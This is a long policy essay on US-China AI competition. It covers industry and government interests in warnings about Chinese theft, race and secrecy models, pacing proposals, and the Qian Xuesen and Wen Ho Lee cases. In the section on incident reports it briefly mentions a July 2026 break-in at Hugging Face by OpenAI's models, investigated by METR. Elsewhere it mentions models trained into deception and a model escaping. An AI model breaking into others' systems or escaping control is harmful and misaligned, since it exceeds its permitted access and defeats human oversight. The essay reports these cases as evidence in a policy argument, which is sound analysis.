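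Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing, which a news photographer captured, said that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group, made a similar case in 2021, warning that one antitrust bill could force American companies to share data with foreign ones. This was closer to a warning about theft than Zuckerberg's argument was, but it concerned online platforms, not AI models.

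Anthropic, unlike the others, has put theft-like conduct at the centre of its case. It says tighter chip controls and action against distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Chinese models compete with its own, so both measures would help its business. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that David Sacks accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or seeking rules that protect it from competitors, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the charge.

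The companies' interests conflict most openly over chips. Nvidia has called export controls "misguided". Lisa Su, the head of the chipmaker AMD, disagreed with Amodei at a September 2025 event. She argued for spreading American technology abroad but accepted controls on the most advanced chips (Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025)). A trade group representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also opposed stricter controls, although Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic.

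They also disagree about open weights. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes rival plans for Washington that differ on whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or containing it. Rules that treat weights as secrets would barely affect a company that already keeps its weights private, but would end the business of one that publishes them. Nvidia gains when people download models, because they need chips to run them. Anthropic, which publishes no weights for its Claude models, warns that anyone can strip the safeguards from Chinese open-weight models.

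### Investors, contractors and security companies

The investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay against safety regulation. In 2024 his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of powerful models. The site said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". A year later the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections. It raised more than $100 million to back industry-friendly candidates and oppose policies that might help China overtake the United States.

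Leopold Aschenbrenner made money from the argument more directly. In 2024, after leaving OpenAI, he published an essay that called for a trillion dollars' worth of data centres and power plants to beat China. He then started a hedge fund that invested in chips, energy and data centres. The fund grew to $45 billion before it collapsed in July 2026, according to Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* (2026). But he had warned OpenAI's board about Chinese spies before he had a fund, so the fund cannot explain why he first became worried, and he may have invested because he believed his own forecast.

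Peter Thiel claimed in 2019 that Chinese spies had already compromised Google's AI work, The Intercept (2019) reported. He gave no public evidence. At the time, he was an investor in Anduril, a defence contractor that relies on AI. Linwei Ding began copying Google's files in 2022, which shows that Google was a plausible target but doesn't show that Thiel was right.

At a March 2026 conference for investors and officials, one investor said his firm would not invest in China because of an "existential AI race" (Fortune (2026)). American rules already restricted such investments, so he may have given up little by making this promise.

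Defence contractors used the AI race with China to argue for military spending. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. Transformer shows that Scale wanted larger military budgets and profited from them, but not that its warnings caused the budgets to grow.

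Security companies need customers more than they need new laws. CrowdStrike's headline about China stealing AI also advertised its services. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the chief executive of Strider, which sells intelligence on state-backed theft, as saying that spies now target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries. But these companies also see intrusions that nobody else does, so readers can't simply ignore their warnings.

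### Agencies, Congress and think tanks

At a 2023 hearing on the FBI's budget, Christopher Wray said Chinese hackers outnumbered the bureau's cyber staff by 50 to one. The FBI was asking for about $63 million to add 192 cyber positions, which explains why he chose to compare staffing. Agencies have to justify their budget requests, so the setting doesn't make the figure false, but the ratio is little help in judging how many attacks succeed.

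Members of Congress have used the AI race with China for different purposes. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz argued that beating China should come before regulating AI safety, and introduced a bill for a federal "sandbox" that would relax rules for companies trying out new products. The House committee on China has instead pressed for tighter chip controls. At one of its hearings Dmitri Alperovitch, who founded the think tank Silverado and co-founded the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, called computing power the most important input to winning (Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*).

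Politicians gain support by sounding tough on China, whichever policy they prefer. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

Some supposedly independent experts had commercial ties. In 2021, twelve former national security officials signed a letter against antitrust bills that the technology lobby also opposed. AI Now reports that Politico found all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies.

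RAND and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which supply much of the research on AI security, have both received money from the foundation Open Philanthropy. The foundation also gave OpenAI $30 million, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. The foundation wants to prevent global catastrophes, so it has reason to favour research that takes AI risks seriously. But Transformer, the site that published the most detailed account of how companies exploit warnings like RAND's, discloses that Open Philanthropy is its main funder too.

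### What the critics have shown

Transformer documents advertisements, donations, contracts and appointments. For example, Michael Kratsios, who issued the White House memo on distillation, used to be a managing director at Scale AI. Sacks had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Transformer infers from this record and from Chinese policy documents that the industry has overstated the race and distorted policy, but accepts that some advocates are sincere.

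That inference is strongest on China's aims. Beijing's main AI plan aims to spread AI through industry and does not mention AGI. This is good evidence against the claim that the Chinese government is devoting everything to a race for AGI, but poor evidence about espionage, because a government that wants AI in its factories may also want to steal it.

AI Now documents how companies invoked China to argue against antitrust and privacy laws and for subsidies. It infers that they did so cynically, but their statements alone cannot prove this. It does show that some of their claims were weak. For instance, lobbyists described China as a place without rules while Beijing was passing data-protection laws and tightening antitrust enforcement against Alibaba and Tencent. The argument did not always work, and President Biden's 2021 competition order rejected the idea that America should tolerate domestic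 monopolies to match foreign ones.

The Guardian's September 2026 analysis, republished by ChinaTechNews as *China bogeyman looms large over American firms’ AI doomsday scenario* (2026), gives a more mixed explanation. According to a Chinese summary, 观察者网's *“不能让中国追上”，美国AI巨头越来越鹰* (2026), the analysis found economic self-interest behind the industry's fear of China, but also a deep-rooted hawkishness. The evidence includes AI companies hiring former Biden and Trump officials for their policy teams, and Anthropic spending millions of dollars to lobby for stricter regulation while promising to oppose anything that might let China catch up.

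Self-interest alone explains Meta's record more easily than Anthropic's, since few companies pay to lobby for rules on themselves. Anthropic's lobbying may still be self-interested if, as Sacks charges, it is an attempt at regulatory capture. Another possible explanation is that Amodei believes what he says, as a Brookings researcher quoted in the Chinese summary seems to think.

Alvin Graylin draws on about two decades of working in China. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that Chinese regulators had checked 700 or 800 models before release, and that Beijing had declined Nvidia's H200 chips to protect its own chipmakers. He infers from this that China is pursuing a different goal in AI and that American companies could slow down safely. But the checks cover political messaging as well as safety, so their number does not show whether China would slow its most advanced research. Graylin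 also considers terrorists and criminal hackers a bigger danger than either government. He has worked in cybersecurity, so this is an informed judgement, but he gives no figures for it.

### The same fear behind opposite policies

In January 2025, Sacks used DeepSeek's release of R1 to support fewer rules on AI. He said the model proved that President Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, which Sacks said had "hamstrung" American companies. Amodei, by contrast, argued the same month that DeepSeek's progress made tighter chip controls more important.

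The order that Trump revoked required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government how they protected their weights. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to secure such models against sophisticated attackers. In both cases, opponents cited China in arguing against measures that would have made Chinese theft harder or told the government more about developers' defences. They may have objected to other parts of the order and the bill, but anyone who mainly feared theft would have wanted to keep these provisions.

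Critics are therefore right that companies have used fear of China to avoid regulation. But that fear is also one of the main arguments for making developers improve their security, so not everyone who raises it opposes regulation.

### Interests in playing the threat down

China's government gains if Americans stop worrying about theft, and its media encourage them to stop. *Innovation or 'theft'?*, from the state broadcaster CGTN, calls the charge against DeepSeek a political label for routine engineering. "Routine engineering" is a fair description of the technique, but the article does not discuss the alleged use of fraudulent accounts. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), from the party-owned Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who said that anxiety about China was distorting American policy.

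China Daily's *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026) accuses American politicians of hypocrisy because American companies use and distill Chinese open-weight models. It also reports that the investor Kevin O'Leary claimed on Fox News that Chinese money was funding opponents of data centres in Utah, then admitted he had no evidence. Fox apologised on air. China Daily had an obvious motive for publicising the story, but O'Leary's claim was still unsupported.

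Chinese media also republish Western criticism, and the Chinese summary of the Guardian's analysis opens by calling the American story absurd. Readers who distrust Chinese media still have to judge the Guardian's evidence on its merits.

Some Americans have similar incentives. Nvidia would sell more chips if Washington were less afraid of Chinese AI. Chris Hyams, who sits on the board of a super PAC that campaigns for AI regulation, argued in September 2026 that the real danger was reckless acceleration, not China (Hyams 2026, *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*). Hugging Face hosts many Chinese models, and a draft on its site, *China's AI Policies*, says that American companies' own figures show only modest distillation. The figures for DeepSeek, at least, support that view.

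Anthropic says that the people in China who call chip controls futile are mostly officials and state media, while executives at Chinese AI companies complain that they cannot get enough chips. The executives' complaints are more credible because they contradict the official line. But Anthropic wants tighter controls, so it has good reason to quote them.

### Why an interest does not refute a claim

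A warning is informative only if the speaker would have been less likely to give it if there were no danger. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that spies have broken into a developer's network. An independent investigator and a security vendor each examine the network, and the reader guesses how likely each would be to raise the alarm.

| Who examines the network | Chance of a warning if spies are inside | Chance of a warning if they are not | Reader's estimate after a warning | Reader's estimate after an all-clear |
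|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent investigator | 80% | 10% | 77% | 9% |
| Vendor who sells protection | 95% | 80% | 34% | 10% |

The vendor's warning barely changes the estimate, because the vendor would probably have given it anyway. But it does not push the estimate below 30%, because having an interest in a claim does not make the claim false. An all-clear from the vendor is almost as informative as one from the investigator, because it goes against the vendor's interest. For the same reason, what people do against their own interests is better evidence of what they believe than what they say when they have nothing to lose by saying it.

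### Behaviour that costs something

AI companies have hired many more people to catch spies. Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence by mid-November 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, according to workforce data compiled by Reuters and cited in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). OpenAI hired 22, up from nine the year before, and Nvidia hired 16. Most of these jobs pay $200,000 to $500,000, so Anthropic's 33 recruits probably cost it between $6.6 million and $16.5 million a year. Companies have also accepted some inconvenience. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the building that houses its most advanced AI laboratory, Constantin reports.

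The hiring suggests that the companies do fear spies, since an investigator whom customers never meet brings little publicity. But it doesn't show that they fear China most. Anthropic told investors that people had applied for jobs under false identities, a method that North Korean groups often use, and that competitors as well as states might pressure its staff.

Intelligence Online's *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (2026) links the recruitment of former intelligence officials to the pursuit of government contracts. That explanation fits the hiring of prominent advisers, such as the former CIA deputy director on Anthropic's national security council, better than the hiring of people who investigate employees.

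An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times in 2025 that refusing to serve Chinese-owned companies would reduce the company's revenue by hundreds of millions of dollars. The ban also benefits Anthropic by making it harder for competitors to distill Claude, but the size of the expected loss suggests that its concern about China is sincere.

Companies that promote fear of foreign access cannot control how the government acts on that fear. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Will Be Powered by AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House barred foreigners, including Anthropic's own noncitizen employees, from using the company's newest models.

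The government has acted less consistently. In 2023 the Justice and Commerce Departments created the Disruptive Technology Strike Force to stop adversaries "trying to siphon off our most advanced technology" (*Justice and Commerce Departments Announce Creation of Disruptive Technology Strike Force*). In 2025 the law firm Pryor Cashman expected the Trump administration to keep enforcing export controls aggressively, and noted that the commerce secretary had spoken of a "relentless threat" from China. The administration later disbanded the strike force, The New York Times reported, citing six people.

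A White House official told the newspaper that the administration had taken other enforcement and counterintelligence measures, IANS reported. Some of these measures are public. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert AI servers to China (Justice Department, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In November the Justice Department set up a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI (Dille, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, 2026). The end of the strike force suggests that officials gave technology theft a lower priority than their speeches implied, but not that they considered it harmless.

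Easing chip exports is harder to reconcile with the warnings about Chinese theft, because access to advanced chips would make stolen model weights easier to use. In 2025 the Trump administration planned to let Nvidia and AMD sell some chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, which gave the government a financial interest in the sales. It later offered to let China buy Nvidia's H200.

Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the policy change partly to technology companies seeking profits abroad. Sacks justified it strategically, saying China would have less incentive to develop its own chips if it could buy American ones. An official could believe this and still fear Chinese spies. It is much harder to believe that a lead of a few months will decide the century and still sell China the chips to close that lead. However, the agencies that warned about distillation did not decide to sell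 the chips, so the sales are evidence of the White House's priorities, not of whether the agencies meant their warnings.

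## Whether fear of theft supports racing or secrecy

Some people who fear Chinese theft conclude that the United States should build advanced AI faster and keep more of the work secret. Their fear is a much better reason for some kinds of secrecy than for speed, because if theft is as easy as they say, faster American progress mostly gives China better technology sooner.

### The racing argument

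Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the best-known version of this argument in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, mainly in the chapters *Lock Down the Labs* and *The Free World Must Prevail*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. China wants the most advanced AI, or soon will.
2. Chinese spies can steal it from American developers.
3. A theft could erase the American lead, and even a few months' lead in superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could decide a military contest.
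4. The Chinese government would use such AI to dominate other countries, and would neglect safety in its hurry to build it.
5. The United States must therefore move faster and lock down its laboratories.

Later versions of the argument emphasize different points. War on the Rocks (2025) called Chinese espionage "an active siege" and added Russia to the list of likely thieves. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* says theft and sabotage have kept Chinese developers from falling irrecoverably behind, and calls for the United States to "go on offense". Anthropic's 2026 paper on competition with China relies mostly on the fourth premise and on America's advantage in chips.

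The first premise was partly a forecast, since Aschenbrenner thought Beijing had not yet grasped how important AGI would be and so its spies were not yet making their greatest efforts. American secrecy may itself give China's spies a reason to try harder. Lohn told the congressional commission that because Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model, China would have to steal it to find out what it could do. He added that AI companies are even more attractive targets because they hold lists of thousands of newly found software flaws.

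Aschenbrenner predicted in June 2024 that American developers would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed without public evidence of such a leak, though spies could have taken a short description of a method unnoticed. He also quoted Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was already getting "nightly downloads" of all American AI research and code.

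If Andreessen was right, stolen research did not erase the American lead. Mahmood's testimony cites an estimate by Epoch AI that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. If he was wrong, theft is harder than people who make the argument assume. They can still say that theft cut a lead of years to one of months. But in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin gives another reason why China has stayed close, which is that researchers there publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers, and about half of all AI researchers were born and educated in China.

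Graylin also disputes the third premise. He sees no finish line in AI, and notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. Armed forces are also slow to adopt new models. The Pentagon can take more than a year to certify one for its more sensitive work, and reportedly used a 20-month-old Claude model to plan operations against Iran. A lead of a few months could therefore disappear before the armed forces benefited from it. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* argues that the decisive moment always seems to be two years away.

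The best reply is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that this was the main reason progress had become drastically faster since about the summer (Amodei 2026). If that continues, a six-month lead will mean a much larger gap in capability than it used to. The leader would still need factories, minerals and trained people to turn its better model into working weapons.

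Amodei also defends the fourth premise, arguing that AI projects tied to the Communist Party would take risks that American companies avoid and could give China military dominance. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but calls the claim about dominance "more asserted than demonstrated". Some Chinese researchers reason much as Amodei does. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek engineer who says he has to join the "cruel arms race" because other companies would carry on without him. He especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. One engineer's distrust is little evidence of what the Chinese government would do with superintelligence, but it suggests that American talk of staying ahead can motivate Chinese researchers to compete.

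### Speed compared with security

The conclusion joins two policies that can work against each other. Suppose American developers lead by *L* months, and that a theft with probability *p* would erase the whole lead. On average they keep:

Expected lead = (1 − *p*) × *L*

The table starts from a seven-month lead. It compares gaining two more months through faster research with halving the chance of theft.

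| Chance of theft | Expected lead now | With two more months of lead | With half the chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.3 months | 8.1 months | 6.7 months |
| 50% | 3.5 months | 4.5 months | 5.3 months |
| 90% | 0.7 months | 0.9 months | 3.9 months |

Security is the better choice here whenever the chance of theft exceeds about 36%. The people most convinced that China can steal American AI therefore have the least reason to want speed. At a 90% chance of theft, finishing a model two months sooner means China also gets it 1.8 months sooner on average.

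Aschenbrenner saw part of this problem when he argued that it would be better to advance at 90% of full speed and keep the results than to go at full speed and have everything stolen. But that compares perfect security with certain theft, and the lead lost by going slower grows over time. If China's pace stays the same, a 10% slowdown shortens the lead by 1.2 months every year. With a seven-month lead and a 50% chance of theft at the start, the slowdown is worthwhile after one year only if it has cut the chance of theft below 40%, and after two years only if it has cut it below 24%. After three years, even perfect security would not make up for the loss, because the lead would be down to 3.4 months, compared with an expected 3.5 months at full speed.

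Aschenbrenner expected American developers to be years ahead if they kept their secrets. A lead that long makes the same slowdown much easier to justify. With a 24-month lead, cutting the chance of theft from 50% to 41% would make up for even three years of slower work. However, *Implications of the AI security gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that defences able to stop a state would greatly slow safety research as well as capabilities work.

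The calculation treats *p* and *L* as independent, which they probably are not. A bigger lead gives others more reason to steal, and developers in a hurry may neglect security. If adding two months to a seven-month lead raised the chance of theft from 50% to 61%, the gain would disappear. However, a theft would rarely erase the entire lead, since the thief might lack the chips to use what it took. This makes the case for speed somewhat stronger than in the table, but it also weakens the third premise.

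### Security dilemmas and races

A state that arms itself for protection can frighten a rival into doing the same, and both may end up less safe. Political scientists call this a security dilemma. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, argues that the problem is worse for technologies with both civilian and military uses, because a rival cannot easily tell which use a state intends. Close ties between Chinese companies, the state and the army add to the uncertainty. Kot traces how American officials responded by moving from restricting particular military buyers to restricting all of China.

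*ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) describes the dilemma in AI. ChatGPT's success made Chinese leaders fear that they were falling behind and that the technology threatened their political control. They regulated the technology and pushed for better Chinese models. DeepSeek's success then alarmed the United States.

Better security for model weights is not threatening by itself, but it becomes more alarming if Beijing also believes that American developers are racing towards a decisive weapon behind that protection. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that Chinese leaders who thought AGI was close might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before an American advantage became permanent. Both this warning and much of the case for racing rely on speculation about Chinese leaders' thinking.

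Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, modelled how a race affects safety. Each team gives up some of its capability to make its AI safer, and the team with the most left over wins. If the winner took too little care, its AI may cause a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. When two teams know each other's capabilities, the model gives a simple result:

Winner's safety = lead ÷ enmity

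Safety runs from 0 (certain disaster) to 1 (no risk), and the lead is measured on the same scale. Enmity also runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a team considers losing as bad as a disaster. If the leader is too careful, its rival will be tempted to overtake it by being reckless, which limits how careful the leader can be.

In the model, a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1 give a 70% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity reduces the chance to 40%, while a theft that halves the lead instead raises it to 85%. The model supports Aschenbrenner's view that a lead leaves room for caution. But it implies that a government can lose that benefit by convincing both sides that defeat would be unbearable.

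Armstrong and colleagues also found that, in their model, information about capabilities makes disaster more likely overall. A team that knows its rival is just ahead can work out how much safety to sacrifice to win, and the leader has to respond, whereas a team that knows nothing would be giving up safety for an uncertain gain. If the teams learn that the gap is wide, the leader has less need to cut safety, but this does not make up for the danger of close races.

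This seems to favour hiding progress, but the teams in the model cannot negotiate. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, presents a newer model in which two firms choose how fast to advance, and finds that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. The two results are compatible, because secrecy may calm rivals who have no way to cooperate while making it harder for them to start cooperating. *AI race*, a reference article on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that publicising the first result could encourage a secretive culture that prevents trust.

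*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants took more risks when they fell behind in a simulated race. They repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices paid more and moved them ahead faster, but raised the chance of a setback if they won or tied. The setback affected only the person who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone, so the experiment is a loose guide to what governments would do.

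In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh criticised the language of racing. He argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese state drive to reach superintelligence first, and that American claims of a race could provoke one while weakening regulation and cooperation. He objects to the belief that whoever finishes first wins everything, which would raise enmity in the model. Two countries can compete over chips and exports for decades without holding that belief or calling their rivalry a race. Kot traces the American struggle over which technologies to sell China back to the 1990s, long before anyone in Washington talked about AGI.

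### What secrecy protects and what it costs

People who call for secrecy often mean very different things by it.

| What stays secret | What secrecy can protect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights and training methods | The lead, and the developer's control over misuse | Slower research and less independent study |
| The abilities of unreleased models | Plans, and perhaps a rival's calm | Rivals guess, spy or refuse to make agreements |
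| Safety findings | Any technical advance they reveal | Other developers repeat dangerous mistakes |
| Incident reports | Unrepaired weaknesses, and the company's reputation | Others stay exposed, and lawmakers lack evidence |
| Evidence behind official warnings | Informants and methods of surveillance | Outsiders cannot tell a sound warning from an inflated one |

The case for protecting weights is strong, because outsiders can test a model without a copy of it. Withholding safety findings is harder to justify, as Aschenbrenner's main historical example shows. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite could work in a nuclear reactor, and Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish. The German physicist Walther Bothe then concluded from a faulty measurement that graphite would not work, and the German project turned to heavy water. Aschenbrenner considers this mistake decisive.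 Some historians consider it less important, partly because another German physicist suspected that impurities had spoiled Bothe's result.

Even if Aschenbrenner is right, Germany's mistake set back only Germany. A Chinese developer that did not know how a training method had made models deceptive could lose control of a model, which could then harm people everywhere. The United States would gain nothing by letting the developer find out for itself. But some safety findings also help developers build better models, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did, so someone has to decide case by case which to share.

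Incident reports have already changed policy. One of Amodei's two reasons for deciding that developers must slow down was the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. He could cite what the models had done partly because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, had published an investigation. If OpenAI had kept the incident secret to avoid helping China, other developers would have had less reason to check their own models. A company can usually explain what went wrong without including details an attacker could use.

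Secrecy about capabilities also limits public debate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages such secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes that developers publish information about how far they have automated their own research. Beijing would learn something about American progress from this, but no more than it would need to judge whether an agreement was worth having.

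Amodei proposes a compromise in which outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's. They would check its safety practices and report incidents without publishing its methods. Each evaluator could also leak secrets, but would add little to the risk from the thousands of people who, according to Aschenbrenner, knew the developers' most important secrets in 2024.

### Pacing and joint guardrails in 2026

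In a September essay, Amodei called for "pacing", or slowing the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The leaders of OpenAI and xAI also called for a slowdown. IFP, a Washington think tank, supports preparing the option but points out that "pacing" could cover many different policies.

Bauschard explains that Amodei thinks democracies can slow AI development only by the length of their lead over China. But Amodei also says that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger, and a seven-month lead doesn't provide that much time. If there is a 50% chance of theft, developers have either seven months to spare or none, and they won't know which if they don't detect the theft.

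Amodei therefore wants to lengthen the lead with stricter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and also seek an agreement with China, but these aims conflict. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called his essay proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei was asking for China's cooperation while trying to hold it back. The ministry and Xiang have their own reasons to oppose chip controls, but they are right that the plan asks China to accept a lasting disadvantage.

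In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) expect Beijing to reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They propose threatening trade restrictions to get both countries to slow down. Opponents of pacing also cite China, and Leavy (2026) called the plan "a gift to China" in a headline. Amodei rejected a complete pause in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

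The two governments have nevertheless started to talk. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. Voice of America reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, though neither government put it in a written statement.

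These talks are evidence that rivals can discuss AI safety without first settling their dispute over theft, but only weak evidence that either will accept limits, since neither has published a commitment that the other could check. The hotline requires less of them, because a government can report that a model has escaped without handing over its weights. But a government can report only the incidents its developers are willing to disclose.

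## Suspicion of Chinese-born scientists in US weapons research

Developers that want to keep secrets from China must decide which employees to trust. The US government faced the same problem decades earlier in rocket and nuclear weapons research, and two of its decisions became notorious. In 1955 it deported Qian Xuesen, who went on to lead China's missile programme. In 1999 it jailed Wen Ho Lee, a nuclear weapons scientist suspected of spying for China, then dropped 58 of the 59 charges nine months later. Chinese spies did obtain American defence secrets in these decades, which made the suspicion easier to believe.

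### Qian Xuesen

Qian came to the United States from China in 1935. He earned his doctorate at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), where he joined a group of rocket enthusiasts whose work grew into the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He worked on secret military projects during the Second World War, and in 1945 the army sent him to Germany to question captured rocket engineers. In 1949, by then a leading professor, he applied for American citizenship.

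In June 1950 the army withdrew Qian Xuesen's security clearance. Mainly because he had attended gatherings of friends at Caltech, the FBI believed he had joined the Communist Party in 1938. Qian denied it. Unable to continue much of his research, he prepared to leave for China, but customs officers seized his papers and immigration officers detained him for two weeks. Prosecutors never charged him with a crime.

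Immigration officials then ordered his deportation as a Communist, while other officials forbade him to leave the country because he knew too much. For five years he lived under surveillance and could not leave the Los Angeles area without permission. The United States let him go in September 1955, during negotiations over American airmen held in China.

A year later Qian became the first director of China's main missile research academy. China tested a copy of a Soviet missile in 1960 and fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead in 1966. Dan Kimball, a senior navy official who had tried to keep Qian in the United States, later called the deportation "the stupidest thing this country ever did".

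Many people have since argued that the United States created the danger it feared. Qian's citizenship application supports this view, because it suggests that he meant to stay before he lost his clearance. But he might have returned anyway, as other Chinese scientists did. Deng Jiaxian, who led the design of China's nuclear weapons, was not expelled. He went home in 1950 as soon as he finished his doctorate at Purdue University. China also had help from the Soviet Union, which sent missiles, blueprints and engineers until 1960.

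In *The Cox Committee Report*, Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) found no evidence that Qian had spied for China. They accepted that his training and intellect had helped its missile programme, but thought it unlikely that China's long-range missiles of the 1990s owed much to the short-range rockets he had known in the 1940s. His main contribution was probably organising the programme and training its engineers. His expulsion may therefore have saved China some years, but China would almost certainly have built missiles without him.

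### The W-88 and the Cox Report

In 1992 Chinese nuclear tests led American agencies to suspect that China was developing smaller warheads. Officials did not think Chinese science was advanced enough to do this alone, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The China Problem*. Three years later a Chinese man approached the CIA with a pile of documents. One of them, a secret Chinese paper from 1988, contained information about the W-88, the compact warhead on America's Trident submarine missiles.

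The paper was good evidence that some secret information had leaked, but it did not show who had leaked it or where. Its source was also suspect, since the CIA concluded that Chinese intelligence had directed the man who supplied it. The Congressional Research Service's *China*, a history of the affair, lists China's possible motives for revealing the theft, such as making its nuclear deterrent more credible or starting a disruptive spy hunt in the United States.

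The public learned of the suspected loss in early 1999. That May, a House committee led by Representative Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen information on seven American warheads, including every type then deployed on ballistic missiles. The Cox Report said this gave China design information "on a par with our own".

Johnston and colleagues replied that the published report offered no evidence for this beyond the CIA's informant, who had brought data on one system. The report did not separate what China had stolen from what Chinese scientists had worked out themselves or read in public sources. Johnston and colleagues also thought it extremely unlikely that stolen information could give China a new generation of warheads without nuclear tests, which China had stopped in 1996. Some of the report's mistakes were elementary, such as the statement that the United States had never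 deployed a neutron bomb, when it had deployed three kinds.

Nicholas Rostow, who had worked for the Cox committee, answered that almost all its important findings rested on classified evidence. That may be true, but it meant outsiders could not check them. The best check was the intelligence agencies' damage assessment of April 1999, which an independent panel reviewed. The agencies concluded that China had obtained nuclear secrets by espionage and that these had "probably accelerated" its work on future weapons. They could not tell whether China had any blueprints, and saw no sign that it had modernised the missiles it had already deployed.

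A presidential advisory board led by former senator Warren Rudman broadly agreed with the agencies. It rejected both the view that China had learned very little and the view that China had nearly duplicated the W-88. Physics Today (1999) also judged that the Cox Report and the press tended to exaggerate China's nuclear capability. The Cox committee was therefore right that China had stolen secrets, but it made the consequences sound much more certain than they were. For example, it said a new Chinese mobile missile could be deployed as soon as 2002, but the missile entered service around 2006.

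### How investigators settled on Wen Ho Lee

Lee, born in Taiwan in 1939, was an American citizen who wrote computer programs that simulated nuclear explosions at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Investigators had real reasons to look at him. In 1982 he telephoned a scientist suspected of giving China neutron bomb secrets. He had also visited China twice and met its nuclear scientists there. In 1994 the government received credible information that he had helped the Chinese with computer codes, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001).

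None of this connected him to the W-88. *The Department of Energy's Administrative Inquiry*, a chapter of the official review that federal prosecutor Randy Bellows completed in May 2000, describes how he became the only suspect. The Energy Department, which oversees the weapons laboratories, had asked a panel of experts what China knew, and they found a limited leak. But the department misreported their findings to the FBI, which made the pool of possible sources look much smaller than it was.

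The department's investigator then misunderstood an answer about dates and ruled out everyone at another weapons laboratory, Lawrence Livermore. Another suspect was removed from the final report without explanation. In early April 1996 the investigator had warned that it was too soon to conclude that Lee and his wife, Sylvia, were responsible, but by 2 May he was calling Lee the "most logical suspect". The department sent its report to the FBI on 28 May, and two days later the FBI opened a full investigation of only the Lees.

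A new FBI supervisor who read the department's report years later called it "a piece of junk" and thought there could easily be 300 suspects. Bellows agreed that Lee deserved investigation but thought he should not have been the only suspect. The FAS Project on Government Secrecy (2001) quotes the review's judgement that the government had spent "years investigating the wrong crime". By 2000 the search for the leak had shifted towards the Pentagon and its contractors.

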